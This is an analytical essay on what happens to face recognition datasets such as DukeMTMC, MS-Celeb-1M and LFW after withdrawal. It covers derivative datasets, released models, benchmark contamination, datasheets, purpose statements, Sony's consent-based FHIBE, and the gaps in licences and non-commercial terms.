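Withdrawing a dataset can limit its use by making the data unavailable or by signalling to researchers that they should stop using it. Peng and colleagues found that neither worked well for DukeMTMC or MS-Celeb-1M, which both went offline in 2019. Among the sampled papers from 2020, DukeMTMC data appeared 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M data 54 times. The sample contained about a fifth of the papers for each dataset, so the totals were probably around 365 and 270.

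| Form in which the 2020 papers used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Pre-trained models | 0 | 26 |

Runaway data is data that stays in circulation after its creators have withdrawn it. Peng and colleagues could still download MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive. They found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but its most popular derivative was freely available.

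Some of the 2020 papers may have been under way before the withdrawal. In an earlier blog post (*Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after June 2019, many of them at the field's leading conferences.

Researchers also had little reason to think they should stop using the withdrawn datasets. Microsoft said only that its research challenge was over. The apology for DukeMTMC appeared in Duke's student newspaper, while the dataset's own page disappeared. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts asking where to get one of the two datasets, including one from a student who needed DukeMTMC for a thesis because other papers in the area used it. When Tiny Images was withdrawn, its creators explicitly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Peng and colleagues do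 not report whether this worked better.

The terms of use disappeared along with the websites. The MS-Celeb-1M licence survived only in a web archive, so someone who found a copy of the images might never learn what Microsoft had allowed.

There are also reasons to keep some copies. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen have argued that researchers should be able to study a dataset if systems built on it still affect people's lives. A restricted archive could allow this without leaving the files open to everyone.

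### From DukeMTMC to DukeMTMC-ReID

DukeMTMC's most popular derivative shows how little work a new use can require.

1. Duke's researchers marked where each person appeared in their campus footage and which appearances belonged to the same person.
2. In 2017 Zhedong Zheng, Liang Zheng and Yi Yang published a version for person re-identification. The existing boxes showed where to crop the frames, and the existing labels showed which crops belonged together. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, a program could do all of this automatically.
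3. The result, DukeMTMC-ReID, had 16,522 training crops of 702 people and 17,661 crops for testing.
4. The derivative became far more popular than the original. In the sample, 142 papers used it and 14 used DukeMTMC itself.
5. After Duke withdrew the original, DukeMTMC-ReID remained available. It accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020.
6. Other researchers built on the derivative. One later version, Occluded-DukeMTMC, is no longer available as a dataset, but Peng and colleagues found a script that recreates it from DukeMTMC-ReID.

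Peng and colleagues treat re-identification as a new application, although they acknowledge that it is similar to tracking. Tracking follows everyone through continuous video, while re-identification can start from a single picture of someone an operator wants to find. DukeMTMC's creators said they had never worked on face recognition and had not intended the data for it. But re-identification usually relies on the body and clothing, and the creators had named surveillance as an application. The change of task was therefore small, and the loss of control was more serious because the images now had a second source that Duke could not shut down.

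The derivative did not obviously break the licence either. DukeMTMC's terms allowed anyone to adapt and share the data for non-commercial purposes, and all four derivatives that Peng and colleagues could check kept the non-commercial condition. They found no clear evidence of commercial use. But the condition would not necessarily have kept the data from a police force, which is not a commercial user.

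Unclear citations made DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative of DukeMTMC, harder to trace. One paper listed DukeMTMC as its dataset and cited the original, but gave the exact image counts of DukeMTMC-ReID. Of the 142 papers that used the derivative, 63 cited only the paper that introduced DukeMTMC-ReID, so a conference reviewer who searched their references for the withdrawn dataset would not have found it.

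### New tasks and new labels

Of the 41 derivatives, 21 enabled a new application that could raise ethical questions. One was SMFRD, which added face masks to LFW photographs during the COVID-19 pandemic so that developers could work on recognising masked people. LFW's creators could hardly have predicted this in 2007. The same technology could identify demonstrators who wear masks to avoid recognition.

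Seven derivatives added labels for sensitive characteristics. Four covered gender, three covered race or ethnicity, and two included other attributes such as attractiveness. Another ten derivatives made smaller changes, such as removing mislabelled images or aligning faces.

Peng and colleagues stress that a derivative can raise such questions without being unethical. Deciding whether a derivative enables a new application requires judgement, so the figure of 21 is less exact than a count of downloads. Their point about cost is more certain. Collecting and labelling images is expensive, and making a derivative avoids most of that work. A team can therefore produce a surveillance benchmark from somebody else's campus footage, even if it would never have filmed a campus itself.

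### What a trained model keeps

Deleting a dataset does not remove the abilities of models already trained on it. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, describe how modern face recognition works. A model converts a picture *x* into an embedding *f*(*x*), a list of 512 numbers scaled to have a length of 1. It then compares two pictures by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results:

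similarity = *f*(*x*₁) · *f*(*x*₂)

The result lies between −1 and 1. The pictures match if this number is above the system's threshold.

During training, the model has an extra final layer with a reference direction for each person in the dataset. In ArcFace, a common training method, this layer scores a picture against the correct person as 64 × cos(*θ* + 0.5) and against every other person as 64 × cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the picture's embedding and that person's reference direction. Adding 0.5 lowers the correct person's score, so the training algorithm adjusts the model until pictures of the same person have very similar embeddings and pictures of different people do not.

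The developers then discard the final layer, which contained the reference directions for the people in the dataset. They keep the part that produces embeddings, because it also works on new faces. Anyone with that part can enrol a new list of people and search for them, even if every training image has been deleted.

A model may also retain evidence of who was in its training data. Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 models to test whether people used in training had more tightly grouped embeddings than others. Such a difference would let an auditor with a few photographs of someone estimate whether that person was in the training data. In the comparison that best controlled for other differences between the images, the evidence weakened as the number of people in the training set grew, so such an audit is likely to be least reliable for the largest datasets.

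Developers release pre-trained models for others to use or adapt, which makes it easy to pass on what a model has learned from a dataset. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub with released models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept Microsoft's non-commercial condition, while nine had licences that allow commercial use and nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues' summary table counts all 18 of the latter as commercially licensed, which is an overstatement because releasing a model without a licence doesn't give permission for commercial use.

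Peng and colleagues also read 14 online discussions about whether companies could use models trained on non-commercial data. One contributor wrote that almost everyone assumes dataset licences don't apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of the programming libraries Keras and PyTorch suggested that commercial use was generally acceptable but would not give a definite answer. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and it cannot show how many companies use such models. It does reveal a loophole, because a company that trained its own product on ImageNet would fairly clearly break the terms but could get much the same benefit by downloading a model that someone else had trained on it.

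### From research benchmark to sales figure

LFW changed from a research benchmark into a commercial one without any change to its images. In 2010 the best system on its easiest task was right 84.5% of the time, too low for most products. By 2021 the best score was 99.9%, and companies had a reason to advertise their results.

Peng and colleagues used archived copies of LFW's website to estimate when each result was added. Commercial systems accounted for 3 of the 38 results from before 2014 (8%) and 41 of the 49 added after 2016 (84%). Part of this rise may reflect academics losing interest once scores approached 100%, but the number of commercial results also grew sharply.

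Peng and colleagues found four companies advertising their LFW scores. One of them, Innovative Technology, claimed 99.88% accuracy and named LFW as the source. LFW's website already carried its disclaimer by then, which they date to 2019, but the disclaimer had no legal force and LFW had never had a licence.

Such a change is fairly predictable. Researchers usually create a benchmark for a task that computers cannot yet do well, and if it helps them solve the task, products may follow. LFW's creators could not have known which companies would use it, but they could have warned about commercial claims at the start.

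The reuse of MS-Celeb-1M has made these claims less reliable. Earlier researchers found that 2,009 people in LFW also appear in MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, so a model trained on MS1MV2 and tested on LFW is partly tested on people in its training data. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an overlap can matter by testing a model on another cleaned version, MS1MV3, before and after removing everyone from the test set who seemed to be in the model's training data. With the system set to make one false match per million comparisons, it missed 13.9 times as many genuine matches after the removal. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. A buyer who relied on the original score would expect far fewer missed matches than the product would produce on people outside its training data.

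### Withdrawn faces in 2026

Researchers still use data from MS-Celeb-1M, through derived datasets such as MS1MV2 and MS1MV3, seven years after its withdrawal. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) uses MS1MV2 to train a model that recognises faces and judges image quality. In *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), Dias, Pinto and colleagues searched MS1MV3 for errors and trained models on corrected versions.

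| Dataset | Connection to MS-Celeb-1M | Approximate size | Example of use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS1MV2 | Cleaned version | 5.8 million images of 85,000 people | Training the model in *Learning to Attract and Repel* |
| MS1MV3 | Cleaned version | 5.2 million images of 93,000 people | Dias and colleagues' error search and training |
| Glint360K | Extends MS1MV2 | 17 million images of 360,000 people | Dai and colleagues' search for overlapping identities, through a public model |
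| WebFace42M | Some names come from MS-Celeb-1M | 42 million images of 2 million people | Training Dai and colleagues' models |

A dataset's list of names can also stay in use after the dataset is withdrawn. WebFace42M's creators partly reused the names from MS-Celeb-1M, so deleting Microsoft's photographs would not have kept those people out of the new dataset. Dai and colleagues' software flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M. Some of these flags may be wrong, since a manual check of 100 flags for a different dataset confirmed only about 69%.

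Dias and colleagues made the withdrawn data more useful by removing near-identical pictures, about 15% of the total. A model then matched its earlier accuracy with 24% fewer training steps. One of the researchers works for Amadeus, a travel technology company. The researchers praise MS-Celeb-1M's role in the development of face recognition but do not mention in the main text that Microsoft withdrew the dataset. They ignored the withdrawal but kept to Microsoft's intended purpose, face recognition.

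These examples show that the use continues, but not how common it is. Nobody appears to have repeated Peng and colleagues' count for recent years.

### When the new purpose is protective

Some new purposes are much easier to defend. For *SEEC*, Nahass, Fleishaker and colleagues (2026) cropped 4.35 million pictures of single eyes from 14 face datasets to train software that could help doctors recognise eye conditions. One source was VGGFace2, another withdrawn face recognition dataset. The researchers say the collection is not meant for identifying people, and they will publish crops only where the source's terms allow it.

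The medical benefit so far is modest. In a test with five types of disease, the best model trained on the eye pictures was right 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a general-purpose image model. The test set had only about 127 pictures, so the difference is roughly four pictures. The new models also located parts of the eye more precisely. These results support further research, but do not show that such research needs pictures from a withdrawn dataset.

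*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a purpose even closer to the interests of the people pictured. Their October 2026 benchmark, UtilFace, tests software that alters a face to hide the person's identity while preserving details such as age and expression. They combined WebFace42M, Glint360K, MS1MV2 and MegaFace into a pool of about 70 million images, then selected 99,928 images of 2,069 people. To balance the selection, they sorted people into two genders and seven ethnic groups, although the benchmark does not include those labels.

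At a setting that allowed one false match per thousand comparisons, only 3 of the 12 methods hid the identity of most faces, succeeding 93–96% of the time. Another seven succeeded at most 27% of the time, and two did not hide anyone. People who used the weaker methods could wrongly believe they were anonymous.

Wei and colleagues state that the licences of all four source datasets permit research and the processing of derivatives, and that none forbids distributing lists of files. According to Peng and colleagues, Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed researchers to "use and modify" the images for non-commercial research, but prohibited them from distributing the dataset or its derivatives. Wei and colleagues do not mention this prohibition. MS1MV2 is derived from MS-Celeb-1M, so unless its makers had separate permission, they should not have published it, even labelled "research-only".

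They were more careful with their own release, which contains scripts, codes for the selected people and file names, but no images, so it may well comply with Microsoft's terms. Users are supposed to get the images from "the original providers", but the makers of MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace no longer distribute them. New users would have to get copies from someone else, and researchers who already have copies gain another reason to keep them.

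The protective purpose is a good argument for the benchmark, since many people would probably object less to helping test privacy software than to helping train a surveillance system. The test needs several pictures of each person, and computer-generated faces might not show how well the software protects real people. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the lack of consent and warn that others could use the benchmark to improve methods for evading lawful face recognition.

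However, the people pictured have had no say. Wei and colleagues offer to remove images on request, but few people could discover they were among the 2,069. They describe the people in their sources as mostly public figures, but about a fifth of the identities in the initial pool came from MegaFace, which drew on ordinary Flickr users. Probably few of the MegaFace identities reached the final benchmark, because the selection favoured people with many pictures and MegaFace has only about seven per person.

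The small size of the final benchmark weakens the case for using withdrawn data. The FERET team photographed 1,199 people in the 1990s, so recruiting about 2,000 volunteers would be expensive but possible. Volunteers could also agree to this specific purpose. Wei and colleagues have not shown that they needed the withdrawn faces, although UtilFace is a better use of them than another surveillance system would be.

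### Responsibility after release

Peng and colleagues argue for stewardship, meaning looking after a dataset throughout its life. They separate blame from responsibility, since someone who did not cause a harm may still be well placed to prevent it. They therefore divide the work of stewardship between several groups.

Dataset creators should say whether their terms cover trained models, keep the documentation available after withdrawing a dataset, and explain clearly why people should stop using it. They could require permission for derivatives outside a list of approved types. Researchers should name the exact version they use and consider whether it suits their purpose. Conference committees should ask authors to justify their choice of data, confirm that they followed its terms, and check whether it has been withdrawn.

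These proposals depend on better records. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier. Only 6 of 60 sampled papers included the data's location, and in 42 papers the researchers could not identify the exact dataset. A conference that wants to exclude withdrawn data would first need a list of the datasets derived from that data.

Stewardship would also give creators more work. Some told Peng and colleagues that the field already undervalues dataset creation and that further duties could discourage it. Conferences could help by giving datasets their own track and reviewing proposals before collection begins.

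A conference rule is probably the most promising of these measures for published research, because researchers want their papers accepted. It would have forced many who used DukeMTMC-ReID in 2020 to explain their choice. But it would do little about companies that never publish, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals do not address malicious users or harm outside research. They suggest that new policies may be needed to make companies disclose which datasets and models their products use.

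## Writing the purpose down and having it reviewed

Peng and colleagues proposed that conferences ask researchers to justify their choice of data. Doing so requires a record of what the data was for. Dataset creators usually write that record after they have collected the images, but a purpose statement written before collection can still change what they collect.

### Datasheets and shorter forms

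The best-known form of dataset documentation is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Their questions run from a dataset's motivation to its maintenance. The section on uses asks creators:

- whether anyone has already used the dataset, and for what tasks
- whether a repository lists the papers or systems that use it
- what other tasks it could serve
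- whether anything about its contents, collection or labelling could make a future use unfair or harmful, and how a user could reduce the problem
- for which tasks nobody should use it

The last question comes closest to purpose limitation, although the answer is only a warning unless the licence repeats it.

Gebru and colleagues added this section after testing earlier questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. They also dropped a section on legal and ethical considerations, because teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. These changes probably made companies more willing to fill in the form, but a company can complete it without stating that it collected the images lawfully.

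Some teams want something shorter than a full datasheet. Google released a data card, a lightweight datasheet, with its Open Images dataset, and the dataset nutrition label also records less. Short forms can leave out important limits. Sony AI's *Data Card* describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a 2025 collection of photographs for testing whether vision systems work equally well for different people. The card gives the intended tasks and the ban on training, but readers have to follow its link to the full datasheet to find the ban on testing law enforcement tools and the procedure for withdrawing consent.

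### Reasons to write first

In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023), Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, who worked at Sony AI, recommend that creators write a purpose statement before collecting any data. The statement should cover why they want the data, what the data should contain, who it is for and which uses are allowed. They warn that creators can adjust a datasheet to fit the data they happen to have.

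One reason to write down a dataset's purpose before collecting it is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more expected than it was. Suppose a laboratory films shoppers to study queues and finds that the faces are unusually sharp. The researchers could list face recognition as an intended use in a datasheet, perhaps sincerely, and no outsider could tell that it was an afterthought. A dated statement of purpose from before the filming would reveal the change and make purpose creep easier to notice.

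Writing the purpose down first also matters for consent, because people can agree only to a purpose that someone has explained to them. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, give the example of Dollar Street, a dataset that researchers have used to test AI systems for bias. Its creators explained how they obtained consent but had not named AI development as a purpose, so the people pictured had not agreed to it.

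Datasheets and purpose statements differ less than Andrews and colleagues suggest. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read all the datasheet questions before collecting data and to answer them as they work. A team that does this gets many of the benefits of a purpose statement, but outsiders do not see its early plans. Andrews and colleagues would address this by having purpose statements peer-reviewed like registered reports, which are research articles whose plans a journal reviews before the researchers have any results.

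### A statement for an invented dataset

Suppose a city wants its traffic lights to give slow walkers enough time to cross. Its engineers might write:

> The city will film 400 paid adult volunteers crossing a mock road on a closed test track, with and without walking aids. The recordings are for training and testing software that keeps traffic stopped until a pedestrian has crossed. Traffic authorities, makers of traffic lights and university researchers may use them for this purpose. Labels will mark each person's position and any walking aid, but will not link recordings of the same person. Nobody may use the recordings, or models trained on them, to recognise individuals, follow people between cameras, infer illness or assist law enforcement. A board that includes four volunteers will consider requests for other uses, and the city will ask every volunteer again before changing the purpose.

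The board is based on Andrews and colleagues' suggestion that representatives of the people in a dataset could help decide how others use it. Five later requests show how much can be decided from the statement.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer wants to train the timer in its traffic lights | Allowed |
| A security firm wants to link each person's recordings and train re-identification software | Refused |
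| A hospital wants to estimate patients' risk of falling from how they walk | Refused as inferring illness, though some volunteers might welcome it |
| A carmaker wants to train automatic braking | Unclear: the software would detect and protect pedestrians, but in a different product made by a different kind of user |
| A researcher wants to check whether existing pedestrian detectors miss people in wheelchairs | Unclear: the test could help people like the volunteers, but has nothing to do with traffic lights |

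The carmaker and the researcher would have to apply to the board, and the statement gives the board no criterion for deciding. The engineers could add that the board may approve any use that protects pedestrians without identifying them. This would cover both requests, but also a loudspeaker that scolds people who step into the road on red, which the volunteers may not have had in mind. More precise wording would exclude the loudspeaker, but the engineers cannot list every product someone might invent.

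The hospital's request shows the downside of a firm refusal. The city could ask the volunteers for new consent because, unlike the makers of a scraped dataset, it recruited the people in its data and has their contact details.

### Should researchers avoid repurposing datasets?

Andrews and colleagues also advise researchers not to repurpose existing datasets. They are mainly concerned with fairness tests that use images collected for another task. COCO, a large dataset made for understanding scenes, has no self-reported gender or ethnicity for the people pictured, so researchers who want to compare error rates between groups ask annotators to guess. Wrong guesses can distort the results and hurt the people described.

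The advice would have hindered fairness research. Andrews and colleagues cite a survey of 28 computer vision datasets that fairness researchers used between 2014 and 2021. Only eight were designed with fairness in mind, and five of those focused on analysing faces. A researcher who followed the advice strictly could have tested some face software but would have had little data for testing systems that estimate posture or detect pedestrians. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that some developers do not check for bias at all because they lack suitable data.

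Xiang and colleagues, including Andrews, also needed repurposed data to compare their dataset, FHIBE, with existing ones. They used COCO images labelled with other people's guesses about gender and skin tone. They also found that person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, another dataset. For one detector, the difference on FHIBE disappeared when they looked only at images that showed most of the body. Somebody who relied on a single dataset might have mistaken an effect of pose or obstruction for an effect of skin colour.

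The advice therefore works better as a default than as a ban. An old dataset can help to check a result if researchers state that the labels are guesses and don't publish new sensitive labels for named people. This defence concerns the quality of the evidence and doesn't address a data subject's objection to the new purpose, since a fairness test on scraped photographs still uses people's images without asking them.

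### FHIBE's purpose and limits

FHIBE is an attempt to make such tests possible with consent. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony AI recruited them through data collection companies, and they described their own ancestry, pronouns and appearance. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, name six groups of tasks that Sony had in mind:

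- estimating a person's pose
- detecting faces and bodies
- aligning faces and bodies
- dividing faces and bodies into labelled parts
- face verification
- image editing

The datasheet dates from September 2025, more than two years after collection began. However, everyone pictured had to sign a consent form before taking part, and Sony required the invitations to explain the project's goal. The invitations mentioned sharing images to "develop and evaluate" AI. Sony now permits a narrower range of uses, which is safer than permitting more than people agreed to. It allows users to test systems but not to train them, except to create tools that detect or reduce bias.

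According to Hutiri and Hoag, users may not try to identify the people pictured or infer sensitive characteristics such as their gender, ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Nor may they use FHIBE to evaluate tools for:

- sorting people into categories by their biometric data
- recognising emotions, or judging character from appearance
- law enforcement or detecting suspicious behaviour
- certain high-risk uses in education, work, social credit systems, immigration and law

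These rules are much more specific than "research only", but they still leave difficult cases. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, by having it choose between descriptions of a person's gender. CLIP more often misclassified people whose hair did not fit a stereotype. Read literally, the ban on inferring gender would stop an outside researcher from repeating this test, although finding such biases is the dataset's purpose. The exception for bias tools is also open to interpretation, since a company might claim that retraining its face recogniser on FHIBE's pictures of women counts as reducing bias.

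Anyone pictured can withdraw consent and keep their payment. Sony promises to handle requests within 30 days, release a version without the withdrawn images and tell every user to delete the old one. It can contact users because it records who downloads the dataset, their organisation and their intended use. Where possible, it will replace the withdrawn images with similar ones. However, withdrawal does not affect software already developed using the images.

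According to Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in October, FHIBE is no longer distributed through Sony's own site but is available through Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony has ended its earlier licences, and the people who held them must delete their copies, though they can download the dataset again under a new licence. Microsoft did not tell users to delete their copies when it withdrew MS-Celeb-1M.

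### Who is missing, and who consented

Participants could not live in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, in mainland China or in a country under US sanctions. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four states, which are home to more than a quarter of the US population. The reason is probably the risk of lawsuits under state privacy laws. Illinois, for example, requires consent to process biometric data even from public photographs. Sony had consent forms, so the exclusion suggests that it did not think they would protect it enough. It did accept people from the European Union, where privacy law is also strict. The exclusion has little effect on the dataset's overall balance, because only 6% of the images come from North America.

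Sony also excluded children. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader explains that including them would have made the dataset more useful and diverse but raised complicated questions of privacy and rights. Researchers therefore cannot use FHIBE to test whether a pedestrian detector overlooks children. They would have to collect other data for that, with the agreement of the children and their guardians.

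Even a careful consent process can fail. Xiang and colleagues started with 28,703 images and rejected 5,855 (20%) because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They later removed another 3,848 because they suspected that the person submitting the picture was not the person in it. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage, and they suggest that fair pay may have attracted fraud.

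After these checks, they searched more thoroughly for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 of them online. If the same rate applied to the other 1,617, pictures of about 57 more would be online. This doesn't prove fraud, since people can submit photographs they have already posted. There is strong evidence that most of FHIBE's subjects consented, but it isn't certain that every one did.

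The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. This comes to roughly $74 for each published image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. A large company can afford this for a test set, but at the same price a training set of five million images, about the size of MS1MV3, would cost about $370 million. Collecting images at that scale would lower the price of each one, but probably not enough to compete with scraping.

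### Can a fairness test improve surveillance?

Face verification is one of FHIBE's named tasks. Xiang and colleagues tested three models, setting the threshold for each group of people so that the model wrongly accepted one in a thousand pairs of different people. They measured how often each model correctly accepted two pictures of the same person. All three did worse for people who use she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced the gap to greater variation in hairstyles. They suggest making models less sensitive to hair rather than collecting more pictures of women.

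Suppose a developer follows this advice, and the share of genuine matches that its model wrongly rejects for women falls from 8% to 4%. At a border gate, half as many women would have to wait for an officer to check them by hand. But the developer can also use the model to search a watchlist, because it compares faces in the same way. A woman who changed her hairstyle to avoid recognition would be easier to find. The gain might differ there, because a watchlist search needs a stricter threshold, but it would probably not disappear.

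The terms only partly prevent this. A company that already sells its recogniser to the police is not allowed to test it on FHIBE. But if another company uses FHIBE to test and improve a model for unlocking phones, then sells it to a police force two years later, it has not obviously broken a rule about evaluation. Sony records a user's stated intention but does not monitor technical use. A company may not even need the dataset, because anyone can read the finding about hairstyles in *Nature* and act on it.

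This is a reason to acknowledge the limits of purpose limitation, but a weak reason to avoid fairness tests. A set of 1,981 people contributes far less to a recogniser's ability than the millions of faces used to train it. Two of the three models were trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and the third on VGGFace2. Testing with consent doesn't make those sources acceptable, but leaving the models untested wouldn't protect the people in them either, and would mainly leave women with more errors. If police use is itself the problem, restricting who may buy the product would address it more directly than restricting who may test it.

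### Does documentation change behaviour?

Datasheets have spread since the first draft appeared in 2018. Gebru and colleagues reported in 2020 that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying them internally. Sony's teams now use FHIBE to check their own models, according to AIhub. But adoption doesn't necessarily affect decisions. Gebru and colleagues also note that datasheets take time to write and can expose a company to legal risk, which gives its staff a reason to write less.

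A small experiment provides more direct evidence. In 2021 Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The 11 who had a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This suggests that documentation can help users notice a problem, though it does not show that they would give up a convenient dataset at work under a deadline.

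In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Morgan Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton analysed 114 publications that introduced computer vision datasets. They concluded that creators favoured efficiency over care, universal datasets over ones suited to a particular context, and work on models over work on data. A creator who wants a dataset to suit every purpose will find it hard to write down a limited purpose.

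Xiang and colleagues found gaps even in datasets that researchers use to study fairness. Of the 27 they compared with FHIBE, only four came with any mention of consent, and only one with the cost of collection. The creators of seven well-known datasets had withdrawn them, usually without explicitly saying why. Sony, which made FHIBE, had an interest in showing that its dataset was better, but the pattern is consistent with the earlier finding that only two of 125 sets of creators mentioned consent. These studies cannot show whether better forms would have changed what the creators did, but they do show that, without a requirement, many creators leave out facts that later users would need to respect a dataset's purpose.

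### What reviewers can refuse

University ethics boards can refuse to approve a study before it starts, but much dataset work never reaches them. Andrews and colleagues explain that institutions often treat existing public images as minimal risk, so collecting them does not count as research on human subjects. Even when a board reviews a project, the rules keep it from considering wider consequences for society. For example, an outside board approved FHIBE before collection, and Hutiri and Hoag justify its minimal-risk status by saying that taking a photograph is unlikely to cause physical or financial harm. That is true of almost any photograph, including those in MS-Celeb-1M, and the greater risk comes from what others do with the pictures later.

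Conferences can review those later uses, but they usually do so after the images have been collected. Andrews and colleagues reported in 2023 that the code of ethics at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required researchers to follow their institution's existing rules when they interacted directly with human participants. A team that scraped photographs could therefore meet this requirement without any review. NeurIPS also told researchers in its guidelines at the time not to use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them. Reviewers could refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers, who advised the programme chairs, and the chairs could reject it. Andrews and colleagues wrote that computer vision conferences had not yet adopted ethics review.

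When reviewers see only a finished dataset, rejecting it cannot undo the filming or recall files that the team has already released. They may also hesitate to reject it because the team has already done the work and spent the money.

Reviewing a purpose statement before data collection would avoid some of these problems. A reviewer could have asked Duke's researchers to recruit volunteers, or asked the makers of MS-Celeb-1M why a list of celebrities needed a million names. Either team could have changed its plan easily at that stage. Early review would slow research down, and reviewers would have to judge harms that are still hypothetical. They would also need to check again after collection, because a team may depart from its approved plan, as Duke's researchers did. A reviewer who compared Duke's approved plan with the finished dataset before release would have quickly seen the difference.

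## Licences, terms of use and controlled access

Once creators release a dataset, reviewers can no longer change it. Whether later users respect its purpose then depends on legal terms and on who controls the files.

### How each instrument binds a user

Copyright law generally forbids people to copy or adapt a photograph without the rights holder's permission. A copyright licence gives that permission on certain conditions, and someone who breaks them may be infringing copyright even if they never signed anything. A contract can also forbid acts that copyright law does not cover, such as searching for a face. But it binds only those who accepted it, for instance by agreeing to terms of use before a download, and not someone who later receives a copy from them.

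A behavioural-use licence generally permits use but forbids specific uses that it lists, such as surveillance. It usually relies on copyright, and sometimes also on contract. Under gated access, creators release a dataset only to people who accept the terms or whose applications they approve.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it cover derivatives and models? | Who can notice a breach? | Who can sue? |
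|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | Anyone who copies or adapts the material in a way that needs permission | Adapted images, yes; lawyers disagree about trained models | Anyone, if the user publishes the work; otherwise hardly anyone | The copyright holder |
| Contract | Only those who accepted it | As far as its wording goes, but not once a stranger has a copy | The provider, if the contract allows inspections | The provider |
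| Behavioural-use licence | As for a copyright licence, plus anyone who accepts it as a contract | Usually, because users must pass the bans on | As for a copyright licence | The licensor |
| Gated access | Approved applicants | Only if the agreement mentions them | The provider knows who has the data, but rarely what they do with it | The provider, which can also refuse further access |

The people in the pictures normally cannot sue under any of these instruments. Creative Commons licences, a widely used set of standard licences, do not cover privacy or publicity rights. A person pictured may have a claim under privacy law, but not under the licence. The creators of a scraped dataset are often in a weak position to sue too, because photographers usually own the copyright in the pictures and the creators may hold rights only in their labels and selection.

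### What "non-commercial" leaves open

Many datasets of people carry a non-commercial condition. Creative Commons licences define a non-commercial use as one "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Under this definition, the condition depends on the purpose of the use and not on the type of user, so it does not reserve the data for universities, although readers may assume that it does. Creative Commons' *Modifying the CC licenses* gives the example of a website that improperly restricts a licence by interpreting the condition according to the type of user.

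A non-commercial condition separates paid uses from unpaid ones, and either kind can be harmful or helpful. On an ordinary reading, a police force that trains a face recogniser to find suspects and an army that trains a drone to follow people on foot both comply, because neither does so for money. A company that sold them the software would probably break the condition, but so would a start-up that sold a reading aid to blind people.

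The licence conditions also do not apply where copyright law already permits a use. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a US case in which a federal court held that the AI company Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. If courts take the same view of photographs, a developer who obtains them lawfully could train a model on them without needing the licence or following its conditions.

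### Two bans that are missing from the licence

Some creators who want to exclude face recognition ban it in the documentation but choose a standard licence that lacks the ban. Sony AI's dataset *A View From Somewhere* is an example. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) showed people three faces at a time and asked which looked least like the other two. They collected 638,180 such judgments about 4,921 faces to model how people perceive similarity without sorting anyone into racial or gender categories.

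Their datasheet states that nobody should use the dataset to develop or improve facial recognition. It gives the licence as Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0, which requires users to give credit, avoid commercial purposes and share any adaptations under the same terms. The full licence text has no clause on biometrics, face recognition or surveillance. A police laboratory that credited Sony and charged nobody could therefore use the judgments to improve a recogniser without breaking the licence, even though the datasheet says not to.

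The practical danger is limited because the dataset is small and contains no photographs. It contains only the judgments and the identifiers of pictures in FFHQ, a set of Flickr portraits that Nvidia hosts. If a Flickr user gets a picture removed from FFHQ, anyone who later downloads the images to go with the judgments will not receive it. But because Nvidia hosts the pictures, Sony has no control over them.

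i-CIR, the 2025 collection for finding particular landmarks and products, has a more serious mismatch. According to *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval*, its CC BY-NC-SA licence "forbids biometric or privacy-invasive applications", and derived works must inherit the restriction. The standard licence does neither of these things. It also allows training, although the creators describe the release as being for evaluation only.

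The creators may have added a prohibition to the standard text, since they also mention a licence "with explicit surveillance prohibition". Creative Commons does not let anyone present a work as CC-licensed after adding restrictions. Under the licence, any such addition is a separate agreement, and everyone who later receives a copy automatically gets the standard permission from the licensor. The share-alike condition also requires a researcher who adapts the dataset to release the result under the same standard terms, without adding others that restrict its use. A researcher who passed on the biometric ban, as the creators ask, would apparently break the licence.

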